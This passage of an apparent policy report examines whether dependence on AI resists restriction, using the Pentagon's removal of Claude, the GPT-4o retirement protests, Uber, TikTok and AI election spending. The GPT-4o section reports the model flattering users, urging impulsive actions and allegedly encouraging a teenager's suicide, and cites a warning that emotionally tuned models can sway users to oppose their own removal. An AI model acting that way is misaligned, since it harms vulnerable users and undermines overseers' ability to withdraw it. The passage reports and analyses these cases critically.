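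The removal began with a dispute over a contract worth up to $200 million (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that bars contractors from using its products in military work. President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately but gave the Pentagon six months (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The formal designation followed in early March (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

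A six-month deadline counted from the announcement would have fallen on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that she restarted the 180 days in a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which moved it to 29 September.

The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies allowed for exceptions in "mission-critical" work for which "no viable alternative exists". This was an essential-use exemption, which lets a restricted use continue because it is vital and has no adequate fallback yet. Any unit seeking one had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

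Many users were unhappy. Pentagon staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives, and some delayed the switch while others prepared to return to Claude after the dispute, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The United States was also using Claude for operations in its war with Iran. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing it in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

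Installing another model was the easy part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon. The Pentagon also had to put each replacement through security reviews, disconnect Claude from each system that used it and retrain staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she was especially worried about the early months, when staff who had learned to spot Claude's usual errors might keep checking for those and miss the new model's.

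On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also admitted that, even without the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because any one model might fall behind its rivals.

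Another official was less positive, telling Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about the government's platform, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox, so the remark is a poor comparison of Claude with the models that replaced it.

The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report that relays the BBC. That was 39 days after the original deadline and six days after the last one. (The Korean report speaks of a delay of about two months, which doesn't fit the dates.)

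Officials and the BBC's sources gave conflicting accounts of Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC, as 정 relays it, reported that Maven was one of the systems that contained Claude and that the number of such systems caused the delay. Both accounts could be true if Maven moved early and less prominent systems took longer, but the public record doesn't show whether that happened.

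The Pentagon acted because of a contract dispute, not to protect anyone from a dangerous model. It also had rival models to turn to. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, although an official had told Axios in February that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work. The episode therefore shows how much work it takes to switch vendors, about seven months for an organisation that can order its staff to comply, but not what the Pentagon would lose if it had to give up frontier models altogether.

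However, fear of dependence was part of the government's case. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many built-in limits might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

### Note-taking in hospitals

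In hospitals and clinics, one of the most common uses of generative AI is the "AI scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) describes its use at the Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' organisation in California. Over 63 weeks, 7,260 doctors used scribes in about 2.6 million visits and saved an estimated 15,800 hours of paperwork, or about 22 seconds a visit.

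A randomised trial also found modest time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to none. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with no scribe, and the other made no clear difference.

Doctors may value the scribes for reasons other than saving time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share who reported burnout fell from 52% to 39%. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a new tool may be inclined to like it. But if the scribes caused a fall this large, it would help explain why doctors might fight to keep a tool that saves them so little time.

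Practising doctors can still write or dictate their own notes, so for now they have a good fallback if AI note-taking is withdrawn. The fallback would get worse if new doctors rarely wrote notes during training, or if hospitals filled the time saved with extra appointments. In the second case, withdrawing the AI would mean fewer appointments for patients, a much more visible loss than extra typing for doctors.

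### People who depend on AI without using it

An electrician who wires data centres may owe her job to AI even if she has never used a chatbot. So may a teacher whose school runs on the taxes that data centres pay. Both depend on investment in AI, and without it they would need another source of income.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, most of them in construction. A typical building employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and only about 50 once it is running, so most of the jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new buildings. Many of these data centres do ordinary cloud computing, so only some of the jobs depend on AI.

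In Loudoun County, at the heart of the cluster, data centres provided 31% of local government revenue. Much of that revenue comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value every year unless the owners replace it. If investment stopped, the county's income would shrink even if every data centre kept running, and the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services. Electricians have a better fallback than the county, at least while hospitals and factories are hiring. Finding other work would be harder if a restriction stopped many sites at once and left thousands of electricians looking for jobs.

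Pensions extend this exposure to many more people. In late 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and many pension funds hold shares in proportion to that index. If a fund keeps 40% of its money in the index and a restriction cuts the value of those seven companies by 30%, the fund loses about 4% of its value. Someone with a personal retirement account would bear that loss directly, whereas an employer or taxpayers would usually cover it for someone with a guaranteed pension. The exposure is hard to calculate because these companies also sell advertising, phones and other things that a restriction on AI wouldn't cover.

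Financial dependence on AI changes which restrictions are likely to meet resistance. A limit on training or a cap on new data centres would immediately hurt builders, county budgets and shareholders, even though users would keep their existing tools. Withdrawing a single chatbot could anger millions of users but barely affect construction, especially if those users all switched to a rival that runs in the same data centres.

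## Why people who rely on a technology resist losing it

People don't always resist losing something they rely on. When a bus company cuts a route, most passengers grumble and find another way to work without filing a complaint. So D, the measure of dependence, isn't enough to predict whether a restriction will meet political resistance. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have explained why some losses provoke much more resistance than others, mostly in research done long before anyone depended on AI.

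### Loss aversion

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they already have, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In 1992 they estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains.

Suppose an AI tool saves a nurse 30 minutes a day. If a government forbids the tool before she has ever used it, she misses a gain worth 30. If she has used it for two years, her working day with the tool has become her reference point, and she feels its removal as a loss of 30 × 2.25 = 67.5. To accept the restriction willingly, she would have to value the extra safety at more than 30 in the first case and more than 67.5 in the second, although the tool saves her the same 30 minutes in both. (Kahneman and Tversky's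 full formula also makes each extra minute count a little less than the one before.)

The best-known evidence that people resist losing what they have is an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class. The owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as the other students would pay for one. Later research cast doubt on how general this is. List (2003) found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were far less reluctant to part with what they had. Plott and Zeiler (2005) eliminated the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices by training participants in how the pricing worked and keeping their answers anonymous. Gal and Rucker (2018) concluded that people do not, as a general rule, weigh losses more heavily than gains.

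The traders may be a poor guide to AI because they buy things to resell, whereas a nurse keeps a tool to use it. Telling loss aversion from good judgment is a harder problem. The programmers who would not work without AI for METR's $50 an hour may have been loss-averse, or they may have known how much they would lose without it. Unlike D alone, loss aversion predicts that resistance should be strongest around the day of the withdrawal and fade even if people never find a better fallback, because their reference points move as they get used to working without the tool.

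### Concentrated costs

Mancur Olson, an economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a restriction costs 1,000 clinics €5,000 a year each and makes 10 million people slightly safer, which each of them values at €2 a year. The benefits total €20 million a year and the costs €5 million. But each clinic has good reason to spend €500 campaigning against the restriction, while few people would give up an afternoon to campaign for a benefit worth €2 to them.

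Even among the clinics, each would do best to let the other 999 pay for lobbying. Olson thought groups overcome this problem when one member is large enough to pay for everyone, or when an organisation offers members something outsiders can't have. Many doctors already belong to associations that provide training and journals and can take up lobbying at little extra cost, but people who use a chatbot at home have no similar organisation.

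The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Developers must pay for safety tests before release |
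| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A government withdraws a chatbot with 100 million users |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Only licensed lawyers may offer AI legal advice |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Film studios may not replace voice actors with AI |

Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. This complicates the claim that wider use of AI makes restriction harder. When only 1,000 clinics use a system, those who would lose from a restriction are few and highly motivated. Once half the country uses it, the typical user would lose a few minutes a day, and by Olson's logic such users are about as hard to organise as the people the restriction protects. Heavy users and the vendor still have a lot to lose, and the vendor can reach all its users with a single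 message. Without someone to organise users, widespread dependence would have to make restriction harder through elections, where scattered people can vote against a government without organising.

Olson's theory also doesn't easily explain why scattered groups sometimes win. The United States passed strict laws on air pollution and car safety over the objections of powerful industries. Wilson credited "policy entrepreneurs", campaigners or politicians who make a widely shared harm vivid, often after a scandal. Trumbull (2012) goes further in *Strength in Numbers*, arguing that large, loosely organised groups such as consumers often do well because governments and other allies gain legitimacy by siding with them. An AI accident with identifiable victims might give a policy entrepreneur the same opportunity.

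### Policy feedback

Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both took office wanting to shrink the welfare state. The political scientist Paul Pierson found in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that they mostly failed because the programmes had created their own supporters. When a government starts paying pensions, workers count on them and save less. Retired people then have a shared interest in protecting their pensions, and organisations form to represent them. A politician who later proposes a cut faces voters who know exactly what they would lose. Pierson uses the term "policy feedback" for the way existing policies shape later politics.

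Pierson wrote about public programmes, so his argument applies most directly to public services that adopt AI. If a health service pays for AI scribes and fills the time saved with extra appointments, its patients, its doctors and the supplier all have a reason to defend the contract, and the service will plan its next budget around the savings. A safety rule can create defenders too. If the law requires companies to have their models audited, the auditors will have a reason to defend the rule because their jobs depend on it.

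The effects of a policy or technology can also turn people against it. In 1988 Congress gave older Americans extra insurance against very large medical bills, then repealed it the next year because many of them objected to the surtax that funded it. AI is creating opponents as well as defenders. The share of Americans who oppose new data centres in their own area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026).

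### When voters don't know whether they will gain

Voters can reject a change that would benefit most of them even if they feel losses no more strongly than gains and nobody lobbies them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this can happen in a model of trade reform, and the same logic applies to AI.

Imagine 100 voters deciding on a restriction, such as a rule that a human bookkeeper must check all accounts prepared by AI. Forty of them know they will benefit. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each gain or loss is 1. An uncertain voter can therefore expect

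(20/60) × 1 + (40/60) × (−1) = −1/3

All 60 vote against the restriction, and it fails by 60 to 40. If everyone had known how it would affect them, the 20 of those 60 who stood to gain would have voted with the 40 supporters, and it would have passed by 60 to 40. It would also have done more good than harm, with total gains of 60 and total losses of 40.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a change that hurts most of them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, scaled to 100 voters, 10 know they will gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each therefore expects to gain about 0.015 and votes yes. Afterwards, the 70 who lost can vote to repeal the change. Voters who reject a good change don't discover their mistake, because they never see its effects. Over time, this difference favours the status quo.

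Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey first opposed opening the economy to foreign trade, then became the policy's strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it.

The same inertia protects a rule already in force. If a government had imposed the bookkeeping rule by emergency decree, the 60 winners would by now know who they were and would defeat a repeal by 60 to 40, even though the same voters would never have passed the rule themselves. A ban imposed before anyone used the technology could be just as secure for a different reason. A voter who could not tell whether AI would make her richer or replace her might prefer to keep the ban.

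Ciccone (2004), in a comment on the paper, argues that a rule in force can even win over people it initially hurt, because it gives them a reason to move into the work it favours. Suppose 45 voters would gain from the bookkeeping rule and 55 would lose. The rule would fail a vote even if everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose. But if it were already in force and 10 of the losers retrained as bookkeepers, 55 people would want to keep it.

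Safety restrictions fit this model less well than trade reforms do. An exporter can see that her sales have risen, but someone whom a restriction saved from an AI-assisted attack will never find out. After a safety restriction passes, the losers know who they are but most of the winners don't, so the majority that would defend it may never form. The bookkeeping rule is an exception because it creates visible jobs. The winners could offer to compensate the losers before the vote, but Fernandez and Rodrik point out that once the reform has passed, the winners are a majority with no reason to keep paying. The losers may expect this and vote no anyway.

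### The removal of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users fighting to keep an AI system began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Consumers lost access to the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025).

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. A day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that by 12 August it was again available by default on all paid plans. It also reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

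There were already safety concerns about the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI had released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, and it began reversing the update three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger people's mental health or make them over-reliant on it. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, this happened partly because OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

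The concerns grew after GPT-4o came back. Later in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was moving some emotional conversations to other models even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later reported that mental-health experts had compared the models in 677 difficult conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The company had an interest in making its new model look safer, but the comparison agrees with what it had admitted in the spring.

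On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because people on the free plan could not choose it. If it means 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users at the time, about 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day, or nearly 2% of the 50 million subscribers.

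The second protest was more intense than the first. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement anyway. Posting then declined gradually, much as loss aversion would predict, though people also tire of failed campaigns.

The protesters delayed the removal of GPT-4o by about six months but did not prevent it. They also seem to have influenced its replacements. OpenAI reported that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the model's warmth. In February, unlike in August, users had a better replacement, most had already switched to it, and everyone had two weeks' warning. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI didn't reverse its decision the second time,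 and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered.

Very few people protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days and traced them to 381 accounts. Wu's larger collection, in 38 languages, came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Both counts leave out people who complained on Reddit or cancelled their subscriptions, so they understate how many were unhappy. Even so, a tiny share of users made OpenAI reverse its decision within a day. Olson would not have expected scattered strangers to organise at all, but posting a complaint takes very little effort, and people who are grieving need no outside incentive to do it.

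About 27% of the posts in Lai's sample expressed attachment to the model, while 13% described relying on it for work. Protesters also appealed to rights. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% made claims about rights or choice, compared with 15% of posts that used little or no language of coercion. Because the first group is so small, the difference is suggestive at best. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and found a similar pattern. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equal alternative.

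*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. If so, when developers train a model to please its users, they also create a group that will defend it, whether or not it is good for them. This resembles policy feedback, in which a policy creates its own supporters, although no policy is involved here. A regulator might therefore face the strongest resistance over the models it has most reason to withdraw.

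Users have kept campaigning for GPT-4o since OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Before the removal, some were building their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software call its models, but that access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). In October 2026 a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If OpenAI did so, anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy, and no government could effectively withdraw the model.

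OpenAI now faces a similar protest over its plan to retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December 2026. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks the company to keep the feature for people who depend on it for work, education or accessibility.

A government withdrawing a dangerous model would be in a different position from OpenAI when it retired GPT-4o. In January, OpenAI justified the retirement by citing low use and better successors, and did not mention danger. Users may be more willing to give up a model if they hear convincing evidence that it could hurt them or others. A few thousand angry subscribers can also matter more to a company than the same number of angry voters matter to a national government. On the other hand, GPT-4o's users got a more capable model in exchange. If a government withdrew every model above some level of capability,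 people would lose useful tools as well as a familiar personality, and many more of them would notice.

### Users who want AI regulated

American polls show no sign that support for AI rules has fallen as use has spread, as it should have if dependence turned people against regulation. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figures for February at 63% too fast and 2% too slowly.

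Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use one every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that AI use was rising while opinions of it were getting worse.

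The Annenberg survey is a more direct test because it breaks down opinion by how often people use AI. In June and July 2026, 1,320 adults were asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| AI use in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% |
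| Many times, or almost every day | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy AI users were slightly less likely than non-users to want more regulation, but the gap of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 9, so it may be due to chance. An earlier round of the survey showed a similar gap, but most of the respondents were the same people. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of non-users. But almost two thirds of heavy users wanted the government to do more, and they were the group least likely to complain of too much regulation.

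The survey didn't ask what people would do without AI, so it can't show what the most dependent users think. Small groups that depend very heavily on AI, such as deaf employees who rely on captions, would hardly show up in a sample this size. People who already distrust AI may avoid it, in which case the difference in opinion between users and non-users reflects who chooses to use AI rather than how using it changes their opinions.

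Supporting more regulation also doesn't imply being willing to give up one's own AI tools. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may be thinking of job losses, deepfakes or a model that hasn't been built yet. None of these polls asked people whether they would give up the system they use. Americans have long answered general and specific questions differently. *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (Free and Cantril, 1967) found that many who wanted smaller government in principle supported most of its specific programmes. People might similarly support AI regulation in principle but oppose losing the chatbot they use for their invoices.

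A better poll would describe a specific loss. For example, it could ask, "If the government's safety agency found that the AI system you use most could help people make biological weapons, would you support switching it off if you had to use a weaker one instead?" Pollsters could then vary the harm, the quality of the replacement and how much notice users get. Respondents might still give a more public-spirited answer than they would if they actually faced the loss.

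Broad support for restrictions may also carry little political weight. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, although 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Labow finds that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, so voters who care about it have no obvious way to reward or punish anyone. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) predicts that public alarm will eventually produce regulation, as it did with earlier technologies. Olson's theory suggests that this could take a long time if most supporters care only a little and the opponents care a lot.

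Opposition to data centres shows that AI users may support a restriction when they do not connect it with their own tools. In the Annenberg survey, 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed new data centres in their area. A local ban would have little effect on the AI these users rely on, since data centres could be built elsewhere. A national cap could eventually make their AI slower or more expensive, and nobody knows how many of them would still support it then.

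## How companies turn users into a political force

A company may organise users who could not organise by themselves, because it gains enough from a favourable law to pay for the campaign. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses that plan for such a campaign from the start, which it calls regulatory entrepreneurs. They enter a line of business knowing that they will have to change the law to succeed.

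Some companies start operating without asking permission, where the law is unclear or even where it forbids them. They then grow as fast as they can, often at a loss, so that by the time regulators are ready to act, a ban would anger many customers. If regulators act anyway, the companies ask their customers to complain. According to an earlier draft of Barry and Pollman's article (2016), the ride-hailing company Uber once cut its prices by a quarter in two Californian cities and made up the difference to its drivers. Uber lost money on the rides, but each new rider was another voter who might object if the city banned it.

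The strategy can serve the public. New York's taxi rules had protected the owners of taxi licences at the expense of passengers, who each had too little at stake to fight them. The number of licences grew from about 12,000 to about 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also describes this kind of lawbreaking as a chance for democratic feedback. But Barry and Pollman describe two situations in which a company's popularity is a poor guide to whether the law should change. In one, the harm falls on outsiders, as when a town votes to relax pollution limits on a river that flows to other towns. In the other, customers don't understand what they are giving up. Both could apply to a dangerous AI model that is useful to the people who pay for it.

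### Uber in New York, 2015 and 2018

In the summer of 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit new licences for hire cars for about a year while the city studied their effects. The number of licensed "black cars", the category that included Uber's, had risen from about 10,000 to more than 28,000 in 18 months, according to WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber*.

Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and a link to a petition. The company also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall and argued that the bill would eliminate 10,000 jobs, mostly in communities of colour. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. On 22 July the city dropped the plan.

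The bill would not have taken any existing cars off the road. Riders were reacting to Uber's own forecast of a 25-minute wait, which they had no way to check.

Three years later the city council passed a one-year freeze on new licences by 39 votes to 6. By then New Yorkers were taking 17 million app-based rides a month, according to *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018). Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* reported that Uber again wrote to millions of customers, though it may have fought less hard than in 2015. The president of the Brooklyn branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sided with Uber, arguing that Black passengers needed the apps because yellow cabs had long discriminated against them.

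Gaining users does not always make a company harder to restrict. Uber defeated a proposed cap in New York in 2015 but lost in 2018, when it had more users. One difference was that many of its drivers now wanted the cap because too many cars were competing for the same fares. Six New York drivers had killed themselves in the months before the vote, and a drivers' group blamed financial stress caused by the apps. Courthouse News Service's *NYC Cracks Down on Uber, Lyft With New-Driver Cap* quotes a man who drove for four apps and had come to City Hall to support the cap.

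The three-year delay still mattered, because New York ended up restricting an entrenched service at a far higher level than it could have set earlier. The freeze left existing cars in service, and app-based cars had grown from 12,600 in 2015 to more than 80,000, according to Courthouse News Service. A broader count of hire cars shows a smaller rise, from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. Arun Sundararajan, a New York University professor, said in a news report carried by Pulse Kenya that a cap would hurt the companies less in 2018 because they had already flooded the market.

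### When customers stop siding with the company

A company may benefit from its users' political support without asking them to act. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that politicians often leave large platforms alone because they expect voters to be angry if a rule makes daily life less convenient. They call this "platform power" and distinguish it from lobbying and from the threat to move jobs elsewhere. It requires people to both rely on a company and like it. People rely on their electricity company but don't love it, so they want the government to keep its prices down. They may love Lego but can live without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that Amazon's customers both rely on it and like it.

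Culpepper and Thelen expect this tacit loyalty to break in two situations. One is when customers discover that the company's interests conflict with their own. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting data through the big internet platforms. European users were outraged, and the European Union (EU) strengthened the privacy law it was drafting.

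An event can also lead people to think as citizens rather than as customers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions argued that Uber was cheap partly because its drivers evaded tax. The largest union paid for comic videos in which an Uber enthusiast keeps learning how his favourite service is undermining the welfare state. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017.

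Users' political influence also depends on where they live. Uber's riders vote in the cities that regulate it, while most of Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, which may be why many cities have been stricter with Airbnb. Similarly, if the United States withdrew an American model, users in Singapore might lose as much as users in Ohio but would have no vote in U.S. elections.

Culpepper and Thelen illustrate their theory with well-known cases but acknowledge that they cannot test it systematically. Its implications for AI are mixed. OpenAI can reach more than a billion people directly, and the protests over GPT-4o showed that some of them are very loyal. Platforms could count on broad goodwill in 2018, when 74% of respondents in an international survey trusted technology companies to do what is right, but most Americans now think AI is moving too fast. An AI company may therefore be more like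 an electricity company, whose customers need its product and want the government to control it.

### The TikTok law

The US law on TikTok is the fullest test so far of whether a democracy can take away a popular digital service. The video app had 170 million American users and belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company. American officials feared that the Chinese government could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or secretly influence which videos they saw. The case for the law rested mainly on what China could do in future, so supporters were asking users to accept losing the app in order to prevent harm that might never happen.

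On 7 March 2024 TikTok showed users a message urging them to call their members of Congress about a bill that would require its owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. Calls flooded congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Some members took the calls as proof of the influence they were worried about. The full House passed the bill 352 to 65, and President Biden signed a revised version in April. It gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell, after which app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for supporting the app.

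TikTok then appealed to the courts and the public on behalf of the people who earned money on it. It said that 7 million American businesses used the app, and that a one-month shutdown would cost small businesses more than $1 billion in revenue and video creators almost $300 million. The company's dollar figures measure income earned through TikTok, which is larger than dependence (D) because sellers could have recovered some of it on Instagram or YouTube.

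Public support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024 and was 34% in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center polls. Users' fear of losing the app can't fully explain the fall, because support also fell among non-users, from 60% to 45% over the two years. Among Republicans it fell from 60% to 39%. During that time Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, came out against a ban.

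The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The justices accepted that millions of Americans valued TikTok as a place to express themselves, but they ruled that Congress could act to protect users' data from China. TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January. It came back about 14 hours later, after Trump, due to take office the next day, promised to delay enforcement.

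On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the delay four times, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. A deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. The technology company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each got 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. People disagree about whether this removes the original danger, because ByteDance still has a role in the business.

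Users' reliance on TikTok did not stop Congress from passing the law or the Supreme Court from upholding it, though it may have influenced Congress to allow a sale as an alternative to a ban. Presidential politics explains much more of what followed. Trump credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, one of the Republican Party's largest donors held a big stake in ByteDance through his firm, and the app became a bargaining chip in trade talks with China. A different president might have enforced the law, although Biden, in his last days in office, also left enforcement to his successor.

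The two explanations overlap, since rescuing TikTok appealed to a politician only because so many people wanted to keep it. But having many users isn't enough to save an app. India banned TikTok in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, when the app had roughly 200 million users there. The ban held, and many users moved to Instagram and YouTube.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have so far relied more on political spending than on their users. Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed network, launched in August 2025. It is built around super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The network supports light regulation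 and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By late June the groups that favour safety rules had spent more than the groups that favour lighter ones, nearly $28 million against $22 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. AI companies are therefore paying for both sides of the argument. (Anthropic may also have commercial reasons to want rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.)

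AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for the largest AI developers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

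The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

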